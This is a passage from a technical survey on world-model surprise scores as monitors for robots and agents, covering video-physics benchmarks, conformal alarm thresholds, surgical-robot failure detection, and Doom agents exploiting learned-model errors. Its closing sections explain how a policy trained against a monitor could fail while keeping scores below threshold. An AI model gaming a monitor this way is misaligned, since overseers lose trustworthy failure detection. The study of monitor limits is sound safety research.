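The formula is harder to use on a real robot. Suppose a designer divides the block's positions into very fine bins, because the formula requires a finite number of states. If the true spread is 0.8 mm and the model's predicted mean is off by 0.08 mm, the true and predicted distributions differ by about 0.04. The safe horizon for $\varepsilon=1$ is then six steps, assuming the difference is no larger for any other state or action. The designer cannot determine $\delta$ from the average error on held-out recordings, because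 $\delta$ is the maximum over every state and action, including those that no recording contains.

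## Tests on recorded video of possible and impossible events

In the exploitability results, policies can search for a model's mistakes. Recorded video is an easier test because the people who make the clips have no reason to keep the model's surprise score low. If surprise can't separate impossible events from possible ones in these clips, there is little reason to expect it to work on an agent that trains against it.

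### From infants to matched clips

Developmental psychologists use the *violation-of-expectation* method because infants cannot answer questions. An infant watches two similar scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at that scene, they presumably expected the ball to keep existing. Experimenters usually show ordinary scenes first, to reduce the chance that infants look longer at one scene only because they prefer its appearance.

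Prediction error measures surprise in a video model, as looking time does in studies of infants. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) measured a model's surprise on two clips that matched except for the impossible event. They counted the clip with the higher surprise as the model's choice of the impossible one, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

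If each scene has only one pair of clips, a model might identify the impossible one by a shortcut, such as giving a higher error to any ball that changes direction. The IntPhys benchmark and its successor therefore use four clips per scene. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a silver ball rolling down a path. If a brick is in the way, the ball should bounce off it and cannot roll straight through. Without the brick, the ball should roll straight on and cannot suddenly turn. A model that always gives the turning ball the higher error gets one pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50 per cent.

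### V-JEPA's results

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA is trained on ordinary internet videos with large blocks hidden. An encoder turns the visible part into vectors, and a predictor estimates the vectors of the hidden part. The vectors it is trained to match come from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first encoder's.

To measure surprise, the experimenters slid a window of 16 or 32 frames along each clip. V-JEPA received the first few frames of the window as context and predicted vectors for the rest. The surprise of a window is its latent discrepancy, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted vectors and the second encoder's vectors for the real frames. A clip's score is the average surprise over its windows. The experimenters did not train V-JEPA on the benchmarks or give it labels for what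 is possible.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, which has simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated but tests more rules, and 62 per cent on InfLevel-lab, which uses video of real objects. VideoMAEv2, a model that fills in hidden pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video and were asked to name the impossible clip.

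VideoMAEv2 and V-JEPA differ in their training data as well as in what they predict, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of predicting in a latent space. Bordes and colleagues came closer by computing surprise in two ways for the same video generator, Cosmos. On IntPhys, choosing clips by pixel error was no better than chance, while choosing them by error on compressed codes was right about 85 per cent of the time.

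Accuracy varied a lot between physical rules. These are the rules on which a mid-sized V-JEPA, trained only on tutorial videos, clearly beat untrained networks:

| Benchmark | Rule | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IntPhys | Objects persist when hidden | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Objects follow continuous paths | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
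| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall off platforms | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Dropped objects fall | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Objects persist when hidden | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Objects follow continuous paths | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Objects don't change motion by themselves | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Objects persist when hidden | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Untrained networks should score 50 per cent, so the GRASP clips must contain visual cues that have nothing to do with physics. V-JEPA showed no clear gain on collisions, on colour changes in GRASP, or on solidity in GRASP or InfLevel-lab. The weakness on collisions and solidity is a problem for a verifier that has to catch simulator bugs. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos. V-JEPA's results did depend on its training data. It stayed near chance when trained only on short clips of hand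 movements, but exceeded 70 per cent on every IntPhys rule after training on just 128 hours of tutorials.

### IntPhys 2

V-JEPA had nearly solved IntPhys, so Bordes and colleagues built a harder version. It contains 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, rendered by a game engine in realistic settings. The videos test whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their form, move continuously and stay solid. In every scene the object goes out of view for a while, either because a cover moves in front of it or because the camera moves away and comes back. The answers for 344 of the videos are private, and researchers can get a score on them only through Meta's leaderboard.

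| Model | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, private set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The gap between models and people on IntPhys 2 is wider than it looks. People and Gemini judged one video at a time, while the four video predictors had the easier task of choosing between two matched clips. The main-set figures for models are also the best of many runs with different settings. On the private set, where each model had one run, V-JEPA 2 got 97 of 172 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

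The 2026 results on IntPhys 2 mostly come from classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, so they measure what information those vectors contain, not how well surprise identifies impossible events. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), such classifiers judged roughly 55 to 68 per cent of single videos correctly, for both video generators and encoders. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a score of 78.43 for a classifier that uses V-JEPA 2's vectors across time. However, guessing doesn't seem to give 50 on that scale, since several of the paper's other classifiers score below 42.

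The language models in the 2025 tests are now several generations old. In *WorldPhy* (2026), which compares models' judgements with human ratings of physical plausibility in robotics videos, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 71 per cent accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 67 per cent. Those videos aren't matched pairs, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. They do suggest that asking a current language model is a more serious alternative to measuring surprise than it was in 2025.

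### Average or maximum

Suppose a clip has 40 windows with a surprise of 0.50 each, and a vanishing ball raises one of them to 0.90. The clip's average rises only to 0.51. That is enough to distinguish it from a matched clip at 0.50, because the other 39 windows are equally surprising in both. But a clip of possible events with a busier background might average 0.53.

Garrido and colleagues used IntPhys to test whether V-JEPA detects vanishing objects. The impossible clip in a pair scored only 0.008 higher on average. The clips averaged between 0.56 and 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016.

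Taking the maximum over windows instead gives 0.90 against 0.50, and the busy background matters much less. But the maximum is sensitive to events that are lawful but hard to predict, such as a ball rolling into the picture. If the ball raises the surprise in one window to 0.95 in both clips, both maxima are 0.95 and the violation has no effect on the comparison. The lawful clip would also look like a violation if it were scored alone. Garrido and colleagues reduce such spikes by computing the surprise at each moment with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value.

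Their error rates on the larger IntPhys test set show the trade-off. For single clips, the error rate is the chance that a random possible clip scores higher than a random impossible one, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Rule | Pairs, average (%) | Pairs, maximum (%) | Single clips, average (%) | Single clips, maximum (%) | People, single clips (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Objects persist | 0.3 | 4.4 | 38.3 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
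| Objects keep their shape | 0.0 | 4.4 | 39.2 | 21.9 | 26.0 |
| Paths are continuous | 0.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 29.7 | 38.0 |

When scored by its average surprise, the largest V-JEPA is almost perfect on pairs but poor on single clips. When scored by its maximum surprise, it does slightly better than people on single clips but is still wrong between a fifth and a third of the time. A smaller V-JEPA made errors on only 1 to 3 per cent of pairs when scored by the average, but its error rate on single clips was at least 40 per cent however its surprise was combined. A model that is nearly perfect on matched pairs can therefore be almost useless for judging one clip by itself, which is what a monitor has to do.

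### Context, occlusion and memory

Hiding the crucial moment makes the task harder for both people and models. The largest V-JEPA's single-clip error was 7.8 per cent when an object jumped from one place to another in full view, and 43.9 per cent when the jump happened behind a screen. People's error rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

A model can detect that an object is missing when a screen lifts only if its context includes frames from before the object was hidden. V-JEPA did best on IntPhys 2 with a window of 16 frames at six frames per second, which covers less than three seconds. Bordes and colleagues point out that a window this short makes most of the benchmark's videos impossible to solve.

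They also skipped frames to extend the context almost 200 frames back, and plotted V-JEPA's surprise over one simple scene. Surprise rose when a ball entered the picture and sped up, which is physically possible. But when the ball should have reappeared from behind its cover, surprise was no higher in the impossible clips than in the possible ones. In this scene, an alarm based on the raw surprise score would have gone off at the harmless event and missed the violation.

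A longer context can also make the model miss an impossible event early in the clip. If the first 40 frames serve as context, the first prediction is for frame 41, so an impossible event at frame 30 never gets a score. Bordes and colleagues avoid this by starting with a short context and lengthening it as the clip goes on.

Sometimes the object is already lost in the encoder. When Bordes and colleagues decoded Cosmos's compressed version of one clip, the ball disappeared after a few frames, although it was still visible in the original. They suspect that the ball was too small for the encoder to preserve, in which case more context would not help.

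The best context length also depends on the rule being tested, and Garrido and colleagues chose it for each rule after seeing the results. With one fixed length for all rules, V-JEPA's accuracy fell slightly but stayed above chance. The fixed-length result is more relevant to monitoring an agent, because nobody knows in advance which rule the agent will break.

### Surprise in the wrong part of the picture

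A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and frames where the possible and impossible clips differ, then compared surprise there with surprise over everything the model predicted. The two measures gave different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs for a small V-JEPA partway through training on head-camera video from young children. In one pair, the impossible clip's surprise was 0.069 higher at the violation, but errors elsewhere made its overall surprise 0.017 lower. In another, the overall verdict was correct only because of errors in irrelevant parts of the picture.

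That model was near chance by either measure, and by the end of training the disagreement between the two measures had fallen from 29 to about 11 per cent, so the higher figure probably overstates the problem for good models. Still, another child-video model scored about 80 per cent on continuity by the usual method and 54 per cent when only the relevant patches counted. The same change raised the score of a much larger V-JEPA from 68 to 73 per cent. Averaging over the whole picture can therefore hide real detections as well as produce spurious ones. Xu and Cai mention a parallel in infant research, where the part of a scene that infants look at can reveal a reaction that total looking time does not.

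### One threshold for unmatched clips

Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested whether a single threshold can separate possible from impossible clips. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is possible only when the platform is there, and continuing to fall is possible only over the gap.

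V-JEPA 2 gave the stopping sphere the higher average error both over gaps and on platforms. Its error tracked how the sphere moved rather than whether the event was possible, a shortcut that four-clip scenes guard against. Hristov and colleagues then chose the error threshold that worked best on separate clips and applied it to the new ones. Its accuracy was 53.9 per cent, with possible and impossible clips weighted equally. Accuracy was 80.7 per cent over gaps but 27.1 per cent on platforms, far worse than guessing. The threshold flagged about 69 per cent of possible clips as impossible, including every clip of a sphere landing normally on a platform.

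A monitor built this way would raise an alarm whenever something landed on a table. The experiment covers only one kind of scene, and a threshold is more likely to work if it is set on normal recordings of one robot doing one task, since those recordings resemble each other. But the experiment shows that good results on some matched pairs don't justify a threshold for general use.

Changes in appearance also affected the score. On simulated videos of objects interacting, Hristov and colleagues found that shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered V-JEPA 2's error, while replacing the clip with a single repeated frame raised it. In this version of the score, the encoder processed the future frames together with the context, so the effects may differ when the model is given only past frames.

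V-JEPA predicts without information about actions, whereas a verifier of an agent's behaviour can usually use the agent's commands. Models that take actions as input do react to gross violations. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), surprise rose when objects teleported across a simulated scene. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) swapped in actions or outcomes from a different clip, and prediction errors grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. These violations are much cruder than a ball passing through a thin wall. Hristov and colleagues also found that wrong actions raised the error in three such models, but so did changes of colour. In one comparison with the model DINO-WM, changing the block's colour raised the error by 0.050, while reversing an action raised it by only 0.003.

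All these clips were fixed before anyone computed their surprise, so the tests can't show what happens when a system searches for behaviour with a low surprise score. The colour result suggests one way to lower the score without changing any physical event. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) already use this kind of search in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, where they turn V-JEPA 2's surprise into a reward for selecting and steering generated video.

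## Monitoring robots and agents while they act

A monitor has no matched clip for comparison, but it usually watches one robot doing one task, so its designer can record normal runs and measure their scores.

### Setting the alarm level

Nobody can record every way a robot might fail, so designers usually train the dynamics model only on successful runs. While the robot works, the monitor repeatedly scores a short window of the most recent images and commands, and it raises an alarm as soon as a score exceeds a threshold.

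To set the threshold by conformal calibration, the designer has the robot complete the task $N$ more times, records the highest score in each run, and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the peak at position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, $k=\lceil 20\times 0.95\rceil=19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. If another normal run comes from the same source as the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm only if it takes the top place, which happens one time in 20. This is true however good the model is. With 18 runs, the formula also gives $k=19$, but there are only 18 peaks, so a 5 per cent rate needs at least 19 runs.

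That 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. A particular set may contain only quiet runs. The chance that all 19 peaks fall within the lowest 90 per cent of normal peaks is $0.9^{19}\approx 0.135$, in which case more than one normal run in ten will set off the alarm. The guarantee also covers only normal runs. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it but catch only about 5 per cent of failures.

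The calibration uses one peak per run because neighbouring windows overlap and resemble each other, so windows from the same run are far from independent. Ward and colleagues point out that with one number per run, only whole runs need to be interchangeable.

A single threshold for the whole run can miss a fault. In one simulated task from Domberg and Schildbach, an arm picks up a ball and holds it at a target. The smoothed prediction error peaked at about 1.5 during the normal pick-up and fell to about 0.4 once the ball was in place. When the experimenters then tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a defect, the ball bounced violently in the hand, but the error rose only to about 1.0. A threshold set from the peaks of normal runs like this one would be around 1.5 and would miss the defect. A threshold that varies during the task could catch it, as long as normal runs follow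 roughly the same timing.

### A surgical robot

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a monitor called FoMo-FD for the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot for research. They used two simulated tasks (picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post) and two real tasks on synthetic tissue (pulling tissue aside and inserting a shunt). For each task, a policy learned to imitate 100 or 250 recordings of a person operating the robot, and the dynamics model learned from the same recordings.

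The model receives four encoded images and the four commands that follow them. It learns to turn random noise, step by step, into the encoded image that should come next, a technique called flow matching. The steps can also run backwards. The monitor starts from the image that the camera really recorded and works back to the noise that would have produced it. An ordinary outcome leads back to somewhere near the centre of the noise distribution, and an implausible one ends up far out. The score is the squared distance from the centre,

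$$r=\left\lVert \hat\epsilon/\sigma\right\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the recovered noise and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise used in training. If the possible outcomes followed a simple bell curve, this would reduce to squared error divided by predicted variance, with the same weakness where the model predicts a lot of scatter.

Huang and colleagues calibrated a threshold for each task and camera on 19 successful runs of the policy, with $\alpha=0.05$. They then scored 80 other successful runs and 320 failed ones, covering 20 kinds of failure. The policy failed without interference in 90 of these runs. The experimenters caused the other 230 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open, dragging the needle, adding blood droplets to the images or repeating old camera frames.

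Using the camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6 per cent) and raised false alarms on two of the 80 successful runs (2.5 per cent). On average, the alarm came about one second after the failure began. Over four training runs with different random seeds, the averages were 93.4 per cent detection and 4.7 per cent false alarms, so the main model did slightly better than average. Eighty successful runs are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for two false alarms in 80 runs is 0.7 to 8.7 per cent.

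Huang and colleagues also computed prediction error and model uncertainty from the same dynamics model, and retrained FoMo-FD without the robot's commands:

| Score | Camera | Failures detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Frozen camera detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoMo-FD | Wrist | 95.6 | 2.5 | 9 of 10 |
| FoMo-FD | Fixed | 46.2 | 0.0 | 10 of 10 |
| FoMo-FD without commands | Wrist | 83.4 | 3.8 | 2 of 10 |
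| FoMo-FD without commands | Fixed | 46.9 | 2.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Prediction error | Wrist | 19.7 | 7.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Prediction error | Fixed | 23.4 | 1.2 | 3 of 10 |
| Model uncertainty | Wrist | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Model uncertainty | Fixed | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 of 10 |

The frozen camera shows why the commands matter. Each repeated image looks normal, and a scene in which nothing moves is implausible only when the robot has been told to move. Huang and colleagues concede that a dedicated check may be enough for a fault this simple.

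Badly placed thresholds do not fully explain the poor results for prediction error and uncertainty. When the experimenters chose thresholds afterwards to allow 5 per cent false alarms on each task, prediction error in the wrist view caught only 29.1 per cent of failures and uncertainty 6.9 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for FoMo-FD. Prediction error measures the distance between the outcome and a single prediction, so normal variation also raises the score, and with it the threshold. The uncertainty score does not use the outcome.

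Of the 14 failures that FoMo-FD missed in the wrist view, seven were rings lowered in the wrong place relative to the post and two were misaligned shunts. In these runs the robot may move normally but to the wrong spot. The monitor caught 98.7 per cent of the failures that the experimenters caused, but only 87.8 per cent of those that happened without interference. Failures in use would be more like the second kind, so the monitor would probably catch a smaller share of them than the overall figure suggests.

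The camera's position also matters. The same method missed more than half of the failures when it used the fixed camera, which is further from the instrument's tip. A monitor can also miss a failure if the scene was abnormal from the start, because the model takes the abnormal images as context and predicts what normally follows them, so the outcome may not look surprising. With the fixed camera, FoMo-FD caught only three of 20 runs in which the needle started in an unfamiliar position.

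### Prediction error or uncertainty?

Ward and colleagues found the opposite ranking: uncertainty beat prediction error. Their dynamics model is small, with fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters, because it works on the output of a large pretrained video encoder. They tested it on a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre, which a technician steered from more than 7,000 miles away. The main failure was a dropped cable. With thresholds set for 15 per cent false alarms, the two scores did as follows:

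| Score | Failures detected (%) | Normal runs passed (%) | Overall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model uncertainty | 95.1 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| Prediction error | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.9 |

These figures are averages over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, but there were only nine failed runs and seven normal ones to test on. Each failed run accounts for 11 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the scores. Ward and colleagues' other test, the simulated T-shaped block, had 512 normal runs and 2,048 disturbed ones. But they report only the uncertainty score for that test, so it can't show which score is better.

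They suggest that a single prediction can turn out right by chance even in an unfamiliar situation, so a wide predicted spread is more reliable evidence of unfamiliarity. This fits the explanation from Huang and colleagues. Prediction error responds to unusual outcomes, while uncertainty responds to unusual situations, such as a robot fumbling with a cable it has not yet dropped. In one recording, uncertainty rose while the cable was still in the gripper, which could give an operator time to step in. But it also rose during three aborted attempts to grab a cable, none of which was a failure. It returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, so a monitor that started then would have missed the failure.

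The two studies also measured uncertainty differently. Ward's model outputs a standard deviation directly, while Huang and colleagues drew 16 possible outcomes from their model and measured the spread. Together, the results don't support a general ranking of prediction error and uncertainty, but they show that two scores from the same dynamics model can differ enormously. Knowing only that a monitor uses a world model therefore tells us little about how well it works.

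A learned model may not be worth using when its score is prediction error. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tracked the positions of objects on a table and compared two scores. One was the error of a neural network that predicts where the objects will go. The other, which used no trained dynamics, measured how far each object strayed from the nearest demonstrated path and whether the objects moved together in the usual way. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect alarms and 0 for random ones. The geometric score reached 0.675 on one set of tasks and 0.641 on another, compared with 0.347 and 0.571 for the learned predictor. The learned predictor did better only on a conveyor belt, where objects keep moving whatever the robot does.

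Unfamiliar situations also cause false alarms, because a policy can often handle them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raise an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain. The combined alarm can't go off more often than either of its parts, so the bound on false alarms still holds. But it misses failures when the policy's uncertainty is low, as it probably would be for a policy that has learned to game its reward.

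### A detector that sets its own threshold

Some monitors need no calibration runs. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built one for agents in games and simulated control tasks. It detects what they call a novelty, a lasting change in how the world looks or behaves. Their agents use DreamerV2, a learned dynamics model that summarises the past in a vector $h_t$ and combines it with the current image $x_t$ to estimate a latent state $z_t$. The same model can also estimate $z_t$ with the image left out, or with the history replaced by an empty one, $h_0$. The detector raises an alarm when

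$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_t)\big] > D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_0)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\Vert p(z_t|h_0,x_t)\big].$$

Each term measures how far a partial estimate is from the full one, which uses both history and image. The left side is the surprise, or how much the image changes the prediction made from the history. The right side measures how much the image helps when there is no history.

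Suppose that in a familiar scene the surprise is 1, an estimate from nothing is off by 10, and an estimate from the image alone is off by 2. Then $1 < 10-2$ and there is no alarm. Now suppose the cars in a traffic game turn invisible. The surprise rises to 9, and the estimate from the image alone is off by 6. Since $9 > 10-6$, the alarm goes off. If the image is so strange that the estimate from it is worse than the estimate from nothing, the right side is negative. The alarm then always goes off, because the surprise is a KL divergence and cannot be negative.

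Nobody has to choose a threshold, but nobody gets to choose a false-alarm rate either. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured it instead, and found 1 per cent or less in every unmodified environment. An established method that uses an ensemble had rates of 17 to 43 per cent on four Atari games. They then ran 300 episodes in each changed environment. A selection of the results follows. The last column gives the chance that the surprise is higher after a change than in normal play, so 0.5 means it carries no information:

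| Environment | Change | Average delay (steps) | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Freeway* (Atari) | Cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more |
| *Seaquest* (Atari) | Gravity | 45.8 | 0.949 |
| *Boxing* (Atari) | One arm only | 52.6 | 0.708 |
| MiniGrid (grid world) | Teleportation | 0.01 or less | 0.992 |
| Walking robot | High friction | 5.9 | 0.99 or more |
| Four-legged robot | Low damping | 89.8 | 0.512 |
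| Four-legged robot | High damping | 112.9 | 0.507 |

The detector works very well when the change is obvious in the image, but it is useless for detecting changes in the damping of a four-legged robot's movements. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried a pixel-based version of prediction error, which compares the image decoded from the prediction with the one decoded after the real image arrives. With a hand-tuned threshold, this version was usually worse, but it reacted sooner to the one-armed boxer, after 22.5 steps.

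In another of their tests, the agent had to cross a small grid through a door to reach a goal, and the experimenters disabled the goal. They wanted the detector to flag contact with the disabled goal, but its accuracy was only 0.49 because it also flagged the view back through the open door. That view had always been possible, but the agent had never needed to look back. Accuracy rose to 0.91 after training that started the agent on both sides of the door. A dynamics model trained alongside a policy learns mainly about the places the policy visits, so it may flag an event as novel when the event follows the environment's normal rules and earlier versions of the policy simply did something else.

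In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, a later paper by much of the same group, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) have an agent ignore whichever sensors make its observations most surprising. This preserved performance when sensors failed at random. It would be a bad rule for a verifier, since the camera with the most surprising footage may be the only one that recorded the misbehaviour.

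### When the guarantee lapses

None of these policies had been trained to avoid triggering a monitor. The surgical policies were fixed before calibration, a technician steered the cable robot, and the game-playing agents did not learn during the tests. The failures were either accidental or introduced by the experimenters. Good detection rates therefore show that a monitor can detect a slipping needle or a changed game, but they are not evidence that it would detect a policy that misbehaves while keeping the monitor's score low.

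The false-alarm guarantee has the same limit. It requires the calibration runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Otherwise, the new run's peak is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Ordinary wear is enough to break this condition. Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operators and sensors as causes, and state that their own data violate the formal assumption. They found that the share of normal runs passed did not always match the intended 85 per cent. Huang and colleagues calibrated on the policy's own runs instead of the human demonstrations, and the median scores of successful policy runs were 2 to 8 per cent lower than those of the demonstrations.

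A small shift does limited damage. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give a bound which, put in terms of alarms, is

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\le \alpha+\mathrm{TV},$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of normal runs. If $\alpha=0.05$ and the distance is 0.02, the rate is at most 7 per cent. If the distance is 0.6, the bound is 65 per cent, which is little use to anyone. Not every change counts, however. For a related robot-safety method, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that only shifts in where the policy makes errors matter, so starting a robot further from obstacles may leave the guarantee almost intact.

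Training against the monitor is a much larger change, because it pushes the runs toward lower scores. Suppose that the threshold is 10 and most failed runs peak at around 14. A policy that loses reward for every score above 10 may learn to do the task properly, or it may learn to fail with a peak score of 9. In the second case the false-alarm rate doesn't rise and may fall to zero, but the detection rate, which conformal calibration never guaranteed, collapses. Collecting 19 new successful runs and recalibrating would restore the false-alarm guarantee for the new policy, but its failures could still score below the threshold.

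Wan and colleagues conclude that conformal failure detection is reliable for a frozen policy but less reliable for one trained against the detector. They argue this from exchangeability rather than experiment, because nobody had measured on robots how far a policy can be optimised against a learned verifier before the score stops reflecting task performance. They also note that just filtering runs by the verifier's score has a similar effect, because the remaining runs no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

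Choosing between finished policies also causes the problem. Suppose a designer tests 100 policies on 20 runs each, and every policy fails 10 per cent of the time. Each policy has a $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ chance of completing all its runs without a failure, so about 12 will look perfect, and the designer will pick one of those. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformal Policy Control* that conformal sets are valid for a policy fixed in advance, but that using them to select a policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data and invalidates the guarantee.

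Their remedy is to limit how far the new policy may depart from an old one known to be safe. They compare each action's probability under the two policies and cap the ratio. With a cap of 3, the deployed policy can be at most about three times as likely as the safe one to take any given action. Recordings of the safe policy then contain examples of everything the new policy might do, and reweighting them gives an estimate of its risk. The procedure starts from the safe policy, loosens the cap step by step, and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the designer's tolerance. This gives a guarantee from a finite number of recordings, as long as the environment doesn't change.

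The remedy has two drawbacks for a verifier. It controls a loss that someone must be able to measure on the safe policy's recordings, such as whether an answer contains a false claim, so a surprise score cannot replace knowing which runs were bad. It also rules out any action the safe policy would never take, even a good one. Prinster and colleagues tested it on medical question answering, active learning and biological molecule design, but not on robots.

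*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in principle, there is a conformal method for any data. The paper describes the general method as "exceedingly impractical to compute", but derives practical versions for some cases in which an agent collects its own data.

A designer may keep retraining the verifier while the policy keeps adapting to it. Mahrous and Di Pietro study this kind of feedback in predictors whose deployment changes the data, such as a lending rule that affects who later defaults. They measure the strength of the reaction by $L$, a bound on how much the data distribution shifts for each unit of change in the predictor. They want a guarantee that holds once retraining has settled down. Below $L=1$ this is possible but needs about $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data, which is four times as much at $L=0.5$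 and a hundred times at $L=0.9$. For a monitor, the uninformative answer is an alarm that never goes off, and at $L=1$ and above, no method can promise both the stated coverage and an informative answer in every such environment.

In the example of people who adjust their features to get a better result from a classifier, $L$ grows as the adjustment gets easier. A policy in training can change its behaviour with almost no difficulty, so it would probably react strongly to a monitor. But the theorem is about the worst case, and nobody has measured $L$ for a robot and its monitor.

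Designers may also want to use a monitor's score to help a robot avoid trouble. Ward and colleagues propose as future work that a robot could correct its own failures by searching for the actions that minimise the model's uncertainty. This might well make the robot safer, but low uncertainty would then partly reflect the search, so it would no longer be independent evidence that the robot is behaving normally.

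## Penalising uncertain steps when policies train inside a learned model

A learned model used only to monitor an existing policy doesn't change it, but when a policy trains on the model's imagined rollouts, the model affects what the policy learns. The policy could then earn reward by exploiting any error in the model. Engineers first tried to remove that reward by penalising steps where the model is uncertain. More recently, some have tried to correct the model's errors.

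### Fireballs that never formed

Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play *Take Cover*, a scenario in the game *Doom* in which monsters across the room shoot fireballs that the agent must dodge. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about 60 seconds). They recorded 10,000 games of random play, compressed each frame to 64 numbers, and trained a network to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside this model, using an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and shifts towards those that survive longest.

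In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the model only approximates the game and doesn't keep the number of monsters right. The policy also received the model's internal memory as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. It could therefore search for movements that pushed this memory into a state without fireballs. The reward wasn't the problem, since the designers did want the agent to survive.

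They made the exploit harder by adding randomness. The model predicts several possible next states, each with a probability, and a setting called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how it picks one. The usual rule raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a monster fires with a probability of 10 per cent. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. At $\tau=1.3$ the probability rises to about 16 per cent, and at $\tau=0.1$ it drops to about 3 in 10 billion. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

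| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survives almost the whole imagined game but dies within about six seconds in the real one, slightly sooner than a policy that moves at random. At this setting the imagined monsters never fire, whatever the policy does, so it has nothing to learn from. At 1.15 the imagined fireballs are more erratic than real ones, and the policy does better in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the imagined game is so hard that the policy learns less.

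Scores in the model are highest at the setting that does worst in the real game, so finding that 1.15 is best requires testing in the real game. Randomness also makes every part of the imagined game harder, even the parts that the model predicts well.

### A lower bound on the real return

A penalty on model uncertainty is more selective. Yu and colleagues justify MOPO's penalised reward, $r-\lambda u$, with a proof that starts from a single imagined step. Let $V^\pi(s')$ be the return that policy $\pi$ would really collect from state $s'$ onwards. The model may send the policy to different next states than the real environment would, and the effect of that one difference is

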